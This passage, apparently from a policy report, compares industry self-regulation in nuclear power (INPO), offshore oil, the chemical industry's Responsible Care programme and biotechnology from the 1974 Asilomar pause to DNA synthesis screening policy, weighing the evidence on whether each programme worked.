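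Unplanned shutdowns are common enough to give better evidence. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown was already falling as plants gained experience, and fell faster after Three Mile Island. The plants with the highest risk before the accident improved most. This is consistent with INPO putting the most pressure on the worst performers, but those plants also had the most room to improve.

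INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because every nuclear utility joined, leaving no similar American plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also changed its oversight after the accident, and the utilities' research institute developed standard safety guidelines. Taylor and Wolak point to other causes. The number of companies operating plants fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25, which put more reactors under experienced managers. Some states began to reward owners for running their plants more, and many plants began selling power in wholesale markets, where every extra hour of operation earned money.

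According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), a 1998 MIT study tried to model INPO's effect and found that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. INPO probably deserves a substantial share of the credit, but nobody can say with confidence whether that share is a quarter or three-quarters.

Safety was also profitable for these companies. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running at 91% of its maximum output instead of 63% produces about 2.5 million more megawatt-hours a year, worth around $120 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. INPO's head of industry strategy, Jeff Place, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. At that price, seven shutdowns a year would cost a plant about $70 million. Utilities therefore had good financial reasons to follow much of INPO's advice, regardless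 of how much they cared about the public.

### Secret reports

INPO shows a plant's assessment only to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers. It shares useful lessons with other plants after removing the site's name. The public therefore cannot see which plants the industry considers badly run.

INPO defends keeping its plant reports confidential by arguing that secrecy makes people more candid, and its early history offers some support. At first it sent the reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of them and found them so tactful that INPO seemed to be "pulling their punches", because chief executives worried about the consequences of blunt reports. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), written by a former head of INPO, lists tough language and confidentiality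 together among the things that make utilities accountable to INPO.

The early reports show that circulating criticism more widely made it milder, but also how much influence the utilities had over INPO, the organisation inspecting them. An inspector independent of the utilities might have published blunt reports. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it, and has accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough.

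INPO's secrecy is easier to accept when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects the same plants and publishes its findings, as it does, and when INPO tells the NRC what it knows. The oil spill commission reported in 2011 that INPO met the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. But in *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), the NRC's transcript of a conference session, INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, says that INPO was not "very transparent with our regulator 13 years ago" and is much more so now. If he is right, even the NRC did not know everything INPO knew in the years when outsiders most admired the system.

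### When the checks failed

The Davis-Besse plant came close to a serious accident in 2002, although both INPO and the NRC were inspecting it. In autumn 2001, NRC inspectors were worried enough about corrosion to draft an emergency order to shut the plant down. Senior officials held off on issuing the order, partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances, according to a report by the agency's inspector general. The Society of Environmental Journalists' summary *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* recounts that workers checking the reactor in February 2002 found a football-sized hole in its steel vessel, with only a thin inner lining still holding back the cooling water.

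The owner, FirstEnergy, faced penalties only after the reactor had become dangerous. The reactor stayed shut for about two years, the NRC fined the company $5.45 million, and in 2006 its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million after admitting that staff had given the NRC false information. INPO's inspections had not prevented the damage, and the NRC had let the company's costs influence a decision about safety.

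Critics had accused the NRC of this kind of deference for years. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, took its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. The NRC also issued the Peach Bottom order in 1987, so it could be firm in one case and compliant in another.

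Tokyo Electric's record in Japan was worse. In 2002 the Japanese government revealed that the company had falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants, including records of cracks in reactor parts. A former General Electric inspector had warned the regulator two years earlier, and the regulator had given the inspector's name to Tokyo Electric. The company's president resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors had shut for checks. In 2007 the company admitted many more cases of false data.

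On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami about 46 feet high struck Tokyo Electric's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament's independent inquiry concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, regulators and the company. The company and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but the regulator had not made the company act.

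Tokyo Electric belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which operators founded after the Chernobyl accident and which also arranges peer reviews. Membership of such an association evidently doesn't protect the public if a company lies about its equipment and the regulator helps it avoid trouble. Close cooperation between an industry and its regulator can look much the same from outside whether the system is good or bad, so Peach Bottom is valuable evidence about the American system because the American regulator closed the plant at great cost to its owner.

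### The offshore oil industry

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The commission that investigated the spill recommended that oil companies create a safety institute modelled on INPO to supplement stronger federal regulation. It thought oil companies had a motive similar to the nuclear industry's, since one company's accident had hurt them all. The government could also make membership a condition of permission to drill.

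Oil drilling differed substantially from nuclear power. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of known designs, whereas drilling rigs move between sites and their technology keeps changing. Oil companies feared that inspectors from rival firms would learn their trade secrets, and that cooperating might expose them to antitrust claims. Nuclear utilities competed less, according to Ellis, because they served different regions. The oil industry was also more fragmented, although nuclear utilities had been fragmented too before 1979. Officials told Rees that each had behaved like an "island unto itself".

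The commission insisted that the new institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. That group also wrote safety standards, which one industry representative told the commission had come to express the "lowest common denominator". The group had resisted mandatory safety management systems for years. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, even though many of the same companies worked in both.

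ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reported that the lobbying group and another trade association opposed the commission's conclusion that the problems affected the whole industry. In 2011 the American Petroleum Institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety as part of its own organisation, against the commission's advice. The centre relies largely on audits by outside firms that the oil companies hire. It has no equivalent of INPO's private meeting, where every chief executive sees the others' grades.

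### The reactor start-ups

The nuclear industry now has trouble extending INPO's system to newcomers. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo, backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, hoped to join as early as that year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said joining was possible but did not commit to it. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy did not say whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not respond.

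Some of their hesitation is reasonable. INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors, and many of these companies still have only designs. Aalo said it was too early to commit fully because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors, but that it would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. The start-ups also have design secrets to protect, whereas the older utilities had few. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, reports that INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements so that start-ups can talk to it without giving away their designs.

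INPO also now monitors its existing members' plants continuously instead of relying on a visit every two years, and it places each plant in one of four categories. In January 2026, just under 70% were in the category needing the least attention. INPO wants to raise this share to 90% by 2030.

The NRC plans to inspect plants less, partly because it trusts the industry's own checks. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, who has worked for a utility and with INPO, calls INPO's process far more intrusive than the NRC's. At a 2026 conference, Nieh recalled a plant that planned to spend nearly $1 million answering inspectors' questions that involved no violation, money it could have used to make equipment safer. Maria Korsnick, who heads the industry's main trade association, said there that plants would still have many layers of internal checks.

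The NRC's plan is reasonable for plants with decades of good results, but it is risky even there, because INPO had limited success at Peach Bottom until the NRC intervened. Taylor and Wolak identify another pressure on older plants, more of which now sell power at market prices. In Texas in 2011, the price briefly reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour, while nuclear plants cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn almost $3 million an hour after running costs, compared with $35,000 at a normal price of $50, so its owner would have a strong reason to delay a safety shutdown.

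Lighter federal inspection would be harder to justify for the start-ups, since most have no operating record and have not joined INPO. Some will still have to deal with INPO, because companies that take either of the NRC's two traditional licensing routes must meet a federal training rule, and INPO runs the accreditation for that rule. Insurers may persuade others to work with INPO, since they consult its practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

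## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

American chemical companies set up Responsible Care, their self-regulation programme, because a disaster at one company had hurt them all. Nuclear utilities had founded INPO for much the same reason. But for more than a decade Responsible Care had no compulsory inspections, and by 2000 it had not expelled anyone. Many chemical companies did not join, so researchers could compare members with non-members, which they could not do for INPO. They found no good evidence that membership reduced pollution, though it may have prevented accidents.

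### Bhopal and the industry's reputation

In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas into the surrounding city and killed thousands of people. Some estimates reach 20,000. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Union Carbide soon had another leak, at its pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia.

The chemical industry was already unpopular, and its reputation got worse in the 1980s. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

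Most chemical companies sell to other manufacturers, so the public heard about their accidents but rarely noticed their products. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash contrasts them with drug companies, which also make chemicals but sell them to people who feel better after taking them. The drug industry had no plans for a code like Responsible Care because it saw no need for one.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), the industry's main lobbying group, launched Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership the following year. In the late 1990s the association had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output.

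### What the codes required

Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered relations with neighbours and emergency planning, pollution, process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks), workers' health, distribution, and customers' safe use of products.

The codes specified which activities companies should carry out, but not what results they should achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or using less paper in its offices.

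Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. At first, companies had no deadline for carrying out the codes, and only the consultant who added up the results knew how each company was doing. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Members were also supposed to tell the public about their policies. In 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, phoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and that 17% of those, or about one in ten of all the plants phoned, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information the programme required.

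The association gradually tightened its oversight:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | Members could ask for a review by a team of industry managers and outsiders |
| 1996 | The board set a deadline of the end of 1999 for carrying out all the codes, and a board committee began to receive the names of slow companies |
| 1998 | Each company had to set at least one performance goal and report its progress publicly |
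| 2000 | The board decided to rank members on some measures and show the ranking to all of them |
| 2005 | Certification by outside auditors became compulsory |

The optional reviews of the 1990s were fairly weak. According to Nash, a review team would check that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the team's report and decided who could see it. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000.

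Some companies reportedly resigned from the association when pressed to do better. Its staff said they preferred to help slow members improve. This is reasonable when a member lacks expertise, but it does little about one that doesn't want to spend the money.

### Comparing members with non-members

Since 1987, federal law has required American factories above a certain size to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The rule applies whether or not a company belongs to Responsible Care. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. The programme grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

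They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much each plant would normally emit for its size and part of the industry, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

Companies that joined tended to be larger and better known. They also polluted more than similar companies, which is the adverse selection Lenox later described. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies had changed status, so this test could easily have missed a real effect.

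The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and it improved faster after Responsible Care began. But the faster improvement came from non-members, while members improved at no more than their earlier rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies outside it.

King and Lenox acknowledge some weaknesses in their study. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. The statistical models explained only a small part of the variation in improvement, partly because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment and then stay level for years.

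### Separating the programme from its members

Self-selection makes any voluntary programme hard to judge, because the companies that join may differ from the rest in ways that also affect the outcome. Suppose some plants are hard to clean up and cut their pollution by 2% a year whether or not they join, while others are easy and cut it by 6%. If hard cases make up three-quarters of members' plants but only a quarter of non-members', members will cut pollution by an average of 3% a year and non-members by 5%. The programme will appear to do harm even though it has no effect, and it would appear to work if the proportions were reversed.

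Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure might force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. This would make it cheaper for Dow to join Responsible Care, which would bring in all of its plants, including one in Louisiana. But the pressure in New Jersey would not directly change pollution in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana became cleaner than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join, the programme probably caused the difference.

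This method does not work for companies with only one plant, so for the full sample the study used whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed and how common membership was in its part of the industry.

An early version of their study covered 2,735 plants. In a simple comparison, members' plants polluted about 20% more per employee than otherwise similar plants. After the correction, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5%, too small to distinguish from chance. The companies that joined seem to have been the ones that found it hardest to reduce pollution, so the simple comparison made the programme look worse than it was.

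The final version, published in 2013, was less favourable. It followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, and its pollution relative to its size by 15.1%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so a 15.9% increase would cancel out between three and four years of that decline.

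It is hard to explain why a programme meant to reduce pollution would increase it. Regulators may have inspected members less, or managers may have treated membership as a substitute for cleaning up, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested neither explanation. Their method assumes that a company doesn't transfer cleaner technology between its plants, which is doubtful for a company like Dow. Because the estimate changed so much between versions, the finding that membership did not reduce pollution is more convincing than the finding that membership increased it.

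### Outside certification

By 2002 the programme added little to what the law already required. Federal and state rules covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988. That year the association decided to require certification by accredited outside auditors. Companies had to complete their first audits, at headquarters and at a sample of plants, between 2005 and the end of 2007, and renew the certificate every three years.

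Third-party certification seemed to fix the fault that critics had complained about most. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) tested whether it worked by following 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. The study compared the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at non-members' plants over the same years. On average, it found no effect of certification distinguishable from chance.

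*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft, shows how the choice of measure can change the apparent effect of certification. In a simple comparison using a slightly larger sample, members' average emissions fell from about 190,000 to 120,000 pounds a year per plant, while other plants' fell from 98,000 to 80,000. A few very large polluters dominate these averages, which make certification look successful. In percentage terms, emissions fell by about 46% at a typical member's plant and 50% at a typical non-member's.

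The draft also contained slight evidence that members had begun to do better in 2009 and 2010. Certification may have taken several years to have an effect, but a deep recession around that time could also have cut production more at some plants than at others.

One likely reason for the disappointing result is that the auditors certified management systems. A company had to show that it set environmental goals, measured its progress and corrected problems, but the standard included no emissions limits. So an honest auditor could certify a company whose pollution was falling no faster than its competitors'.

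### The evidence on accidents

The same two economists who found that membership raised pollution also found that it reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction.

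In their slides for the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted 304 accidents that had killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had a higher accident rate, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 elsewhere. But members had larger plants and differed in other ways that affect the risk, so self-selection was again a problem.

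To correct for it, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of hazardous air pollutants in a company's toxic emissions. The law already required companies to cut these pollutants, so a company that emitted a lot of them could meet Responsible Care's pollution code at little extra cost and had more reason to join. They argue that this share should not affect accidents directly, since filtering a plant's exhaust does not stop a tank from exploding. This is plausible but not certain. Companies that handle more hazardous chemicals may also train their staff better, for instance, which would make the programme look more effective than it was.

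The size of the estimate is hard to believe. It implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, almost four times the rate at other plants. For the accidents most closely related to the codes, the same model predicts 6.70 per 100 plants without the programme. The two figures cannot both be right, because these accidents are a subset of the total. The main result was also significant only at the 10% level, a fairly lenient standard, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant even at that level.

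A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Compared with members' actual accident rate, that is a cut of roughly 30%, which is more believable and still valuable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran calculate that even this smaller effect would save $180 million a year. But they assume that each accident causes $26 million of property damage, which is probably too high for accidents such as falls.

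Any benefit may have been temporary. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that other companies caught up. Federal regulators had also introduced a process safety standard in 1992 that applied to both members and non-members. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), which covered 1,136 plants, found that outside certification made no significant difference either.

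### Why a code might prevent accidents but not pollution

If the early reduction in accidents was real, the most likely explanation is that preventing accidents benefits the company. An explosion destroys equipment, stops production, and leads to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. But a company often gained nothing by cutting its releases of the toxic chemicals that plants had to report, because many of them were legal to release.

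Preventing accidents and cutting pollution also differ in cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a plant can prevent many accidents if its managers give more attention to safety, and workers have an obvious interest in cooperating. Cutting pollution often means redesigning the production process or buying expensive equipment. Responsible Care was better suited to preventing accidents. It made chief executives sign a report every year and attend regional meetings where leading companies put pressure on the others, but it could not make anyone pay for new equipment.

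Members may also have taken the safety codes more seriously because Bhopal was an accident. The programme's founders wanted to restore the industry's reputation, and a single explosion can damage it far more than years of routine emissions. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by influencing public opinion instead of fixing the underlying problem, which is consistent with Barnett and King's results on share prices.

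### Stricter rules for business partners

Responsible Care had a clearer effect on the companies that transported and sold its members' chemicals. Nash describes a 1995 study of 16 medium-sized members in which some companies said the programme had changed little inside their plants, while others called it a "whole new way of thinking". But all 16 had begun to audit the safety of the companies that carried their chemicals, and a few had stopped using distributors that fell short. These are the companies' own accounts, although any distributor that lost a contract would also have known about it.

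Chemical distributors soon grew tired of separate inspections by each manufacturer. Their trade association had started its own code in 1991, and in 1998 it voted to make audits by an outside firm compulsory. It also punished members that didn't cooperate, but did not publish their names. It suspended several companies for missing a deadline in 1992, expelled three in 1995 for refusing to submit their policies to an outside reviewer, and later expelled nine more for refusing an audit of their premises.

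The distributors' association could be strict because its members needed the manufacturers' business, and a good audit helped them keep it. The manufacturers had no such power over one another. The distributors' code is therefore a better example of enforcement than Responsible Care, though Nash notes that nobody had yet tested whether the code made distribution safer.

### The association's current figures

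The association defends the programme by pointing to its members' results. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports these changes since 2017:

| Measure | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Hazardous air pollutants | 6% |
| Energy intensity | 5% |
| Greenhouse gas intensity | 14% |
| Nitrogen oxide intensity | 15% |
| Sulphur oxide intensity | 39% |

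It adds that nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities undergo outside audits. The figures show some progress, but without a comparison with other companies they cannot show whether the programme caused it. Four of the five measure intensity, normally the amount per unit of output, which can fall while the total rises. The fifth, for hazardous air pollutants, measures the total, but the reduction is only about 1% a year over the six years to 2023.

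The American Chemistry Council also says it "cannot, and does not, independently verify" the data its members and public bodies supply. But companies must report their hazardous air pollutants to the federal government too, so outsiders can at least check that figure against a public record. A company that lies to the government risks prosecution.

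## Biotechnology from Asilomar to DNA order screening

Biologists made their best-known safety promise in 1974, before anyone had been hurt, whereas the chemical industry adopted its safety code after a disaster. Almost all biologists kept their promise. In 2009, companies that make DNA to order promised to check what they were selling and to whom, but researchers who tested them found much lower compliance.

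### The 1974 pause

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

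In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, and its signers asked for a pause only until scientists could meet to assess the dangers.

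They met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 people attended, most of them scientists. They replaced the pause with a sliding scale of precautions, under which riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They also agreed that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous experiments.

There is no well-documented case of a laboratory breaking the pause. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a secret violation is possible, but a scientist would have gained little from one without publishing the result.

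Loke, who compared six such efforts in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, writes that it helped that the field was small, journals supported the pause, and well-known scientists put their names to it. A large motive for the conference was to keep outsiders from regulating the research. Loke also notes that agreement was far from complete. James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer objected to how the decisions were made and voted no, although all three had signed the letter the year before.

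Scientists also gave up little by pausing. The pause lasted seven months and covered only some experiments with the new technique, so laboratories could work on something else. No company yet sold a product made with recombinant DNA. A scientist who waited might lose a little time, but not a discovery, as long as rivals waited too. A company can win customers from its rivals by skipping a safeguard, whereas scientists sought recognition from other scientists, who were the people asking for the pause.

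Anthropic's promise to pause would have been much more expensive to keep, because the pause had no end date and the company's rivals had not agreed to stop.

### The NIH guidelines

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the country's biomedical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, banned some experiments and required institutions to set up committees to review the work. Scientists who ignored the guidelines could lose NIH funding, and so could their universities.

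Companies did not depend on NIH grants, so the guidelines did not bind them. They said they would follow the guidelines anyway, and in 1980 NIH opened a voluntary scheme to review their projects. The drug company Eli Lilly, for example, sought NIH's approval before growing insulin-producing bacteria in batches larger than the guidelines' ten-litre limit. NIH had no right to inspect company laboratories, so outsiders have better evidence that companies sought permission than that they followed every precaution.

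Companies had good reasons to cooperate. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s, and a company caught ignoring the guidelines would have made one more likely to pass. None became law, but some local governments did act. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work for several months in 1976 and then made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including companies.

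University scientists mostly followed the guidelines, but there were violations:

| Case | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, San Francisco, 1977 | Researchers trying to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before NIH had certified it | They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier; the case led to press coverage and a Senate hearing |
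| Martin Cline, University of California, Los Angeles, 1980 | Cline treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval | NIH withdrew some of Cline's funding |

The San Francisco team was racing other laboratories to clone the gene, and a new biotechnology industry was waiting for the result. The case suggests that the guidelines became harder to follow once working faster could make money. But the breach was one of procedure, and NIH certified the same carrier a few months later.

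Compliance also became easier. As experiments continued without the feared accidents, NIH began relaxing the guidelines in late 1978, and within a few years it had exempted most of the work. The change was justified because scientists had learned that the danger was smaller than they had thought. However, it left unknown whether biologists would have followed strict, burdensome rules for decades.

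Critics say the Asilomar meeting succeeded partly because it left out the hardest questions. The organisers concentrated on accidental escapes from laboratories, set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and paid little attention to commercial use. Scholars such as Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard have objected that scientists decided which risks counted, while the public that would bear them had little say. The organisers could reply that a four-day meeting with a wider agenda might have agreed on nothing. But deliberate misuse became the main worry once anyone with a laboratory could buy DNA by post.

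### The gene synthesis consortium

Customers can now send a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the DNA from chemicals. Most buyers use it for ordinary research or to develop medicines. But in 2002 scientists announced that they had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed that the trade could also be misused. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace how private groups then took the first steps to prevent misuse, including writing software that companies could use voluntarily to check orders.

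In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members make about 80% of the world's commercially synthesised genes. They promise to:

1. Compare every gene order with a shared database of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. Verify who the customer is, and look more closely at anyone who orders a worrying sequence.
3. Refuse orders they cannot justify filling, and report suspicious ones to the authorities.
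4. Keep records for at least eight years.

According to Loke, large drug companies had pressed the DNA manufacturers to screen. The drug companies were important customers, and they were better known to the public and had more to lose from a scandal. Chemical manufacturers had put similar pressure on their distributors in the 1990s. Loke adds that the US Department of Health and Human Services later published guidance that was weaker than either of the two standards the DNA manufacturers had already written. The government's guidance was voluntary too.

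The 80% figure overstates how complete the programme is. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a policy report from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that about 200 suppliers worldwide sell gene-length DNA. If the programme's members were, for illustration, 40 large suppliers that made 80% of the product, 160 companies would still be outside it. Share of sales is a reasonable measure of how much of the trade follows a rule, but the number of companies matters more when the danger could come from a single order.

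IFP gives several reasons why some suppliers don't screen. Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so companies think the risk is small. Preventing an attack would benefit the public, but the suppliers pay for screening. The cost is modest and comes mainly from having staff check customers. One study put it at $14.04 per customer for a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. A typical gene order costs between $70 and $210, so for a customer who orders only once, a human check would cost 7–20% of the price and an AI-assisted check less than 2%.

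Suppliers that skip these checks therefore free-ride on those that screen. Unlike INPO, the nuclear industry's institute, the consortium cannot threaten a non-member's insurance, and a supplier can do business without joining.

### The MIT test

In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether voluntary screening worked. With FBI approval, they ordered fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped the fragments, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test.

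The head of the laboratory, the biologist Kevin Esvelt, wanted the result to lead to better safeguards. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, he argued that all orders should be screened and that only researchers approved by a biosafety authority should receive hazardous material. He also warned that an attack using synthetic DNA could lead to crippling restrictions on research.

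One of the 13 members declined to ship, as did one of the 25 non-members. Two refusals are too few to show whether membership makes any difference, but the test does show that membership did not guarantee that a company would decline.

Defenders of the industry replied that suppliers assess the customer as well as the sequence, and that these orders came from a genuine research organisation. Selling the fragments to such a customer was legal. This is a fair reason not to treat the result as a measure of what a stranger with no scientific connections could buy. It defends the screening itself less well, unless the suppliers recognised what was being ordered and then decided to trust the customer with it.

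The test was also limited to one virus at one time, before the 2024 federal rules, and it counted a small supplier the same as a large one. The researchers withheld some details for safety reasons, which was responsible but makes the work harder for outsiders to check. Esvelt helped found SecureDNA, a nonprofit that provides screening software, so he had a professional interest in showing that existing methods were inadequate.

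According to IFP's report, the broad finding has held up. Experts "hotly debated" the methods of a study published in 2025, it says, but several unpublished studies, carried out with industry and government involvement, also found screening inadequate. The report's writers collaborated on one of the unpublished studies and reviewed two others. They are well informed but not neutral, since they work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects.

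The 12 members may all have kept their promise to screen orders, but the test shows that their screening was not good enough to stop these orders. Researchers could establish this because they tested the screening directly instead of relying on what the companies published.

### The federal framework and its interruption

The US government first tied research funding to screening in 2024. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for stronger safeguards because AI could make it easier to misuse biology. In response, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). (Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA.) Researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework.

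Much like the NIH guidelines, the framework used research grants to influence people the government did not regulate directly. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), suppliers had to screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders, keep records, protect their data and attest that they were doing all this.

The attestation was the weak point because suppliers vouched for themselves. The consortium member Blue Heron, for example, states on its website that it complies and will update the statement "as soon as possible" if that changes (Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron's *Sequence Screening*). Such a statement is useful because a false one could embarrass the company or worse. But IFP reports that later tests found some suppliers that claimed to screen orders were not screening them well enough.

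The framework still changed some companies' behaviour, even abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had begun using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

The suppliers' duties were to begin on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. By then President Trump had rescinded the Biden order behind the framework. On 5 May, he signed a new order directing agencies to revise or replace the framework. The federal health preparedness agency, ASPR, told readers of its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* to wait for the new version.

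They waited a year and a half. The administration's order asked for stronger enforcement of screening, and AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* points out that it also called for a strategy to cover research without federal funding. But a supplier deciding in 2025 whether to pay for screening could not tell what the government would require or when.

### The November 2026 policy

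The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, describes a much stricter system. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards, verify the screening systems and run surprise tests.

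Under the new policy, a researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. False claims of compliance may fall under the law against defrauding the government. New benchtop machines must not make anything without authorisation from a verified system.

Scientists quoted by *Science* welcomed the policy with reservations (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder, although some of its wording was vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and argued that screening should be only one of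 several defences, alongside vaccines and better-prepared hospitals.

The policy's largest gap, like the framework's, is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. Under the policy, implementation should encourage screening of all orders, but NTI finds no mechanism for this. A later president can also rewrite the policy, as the industry learned in 2025.

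### The bills in Congress and California

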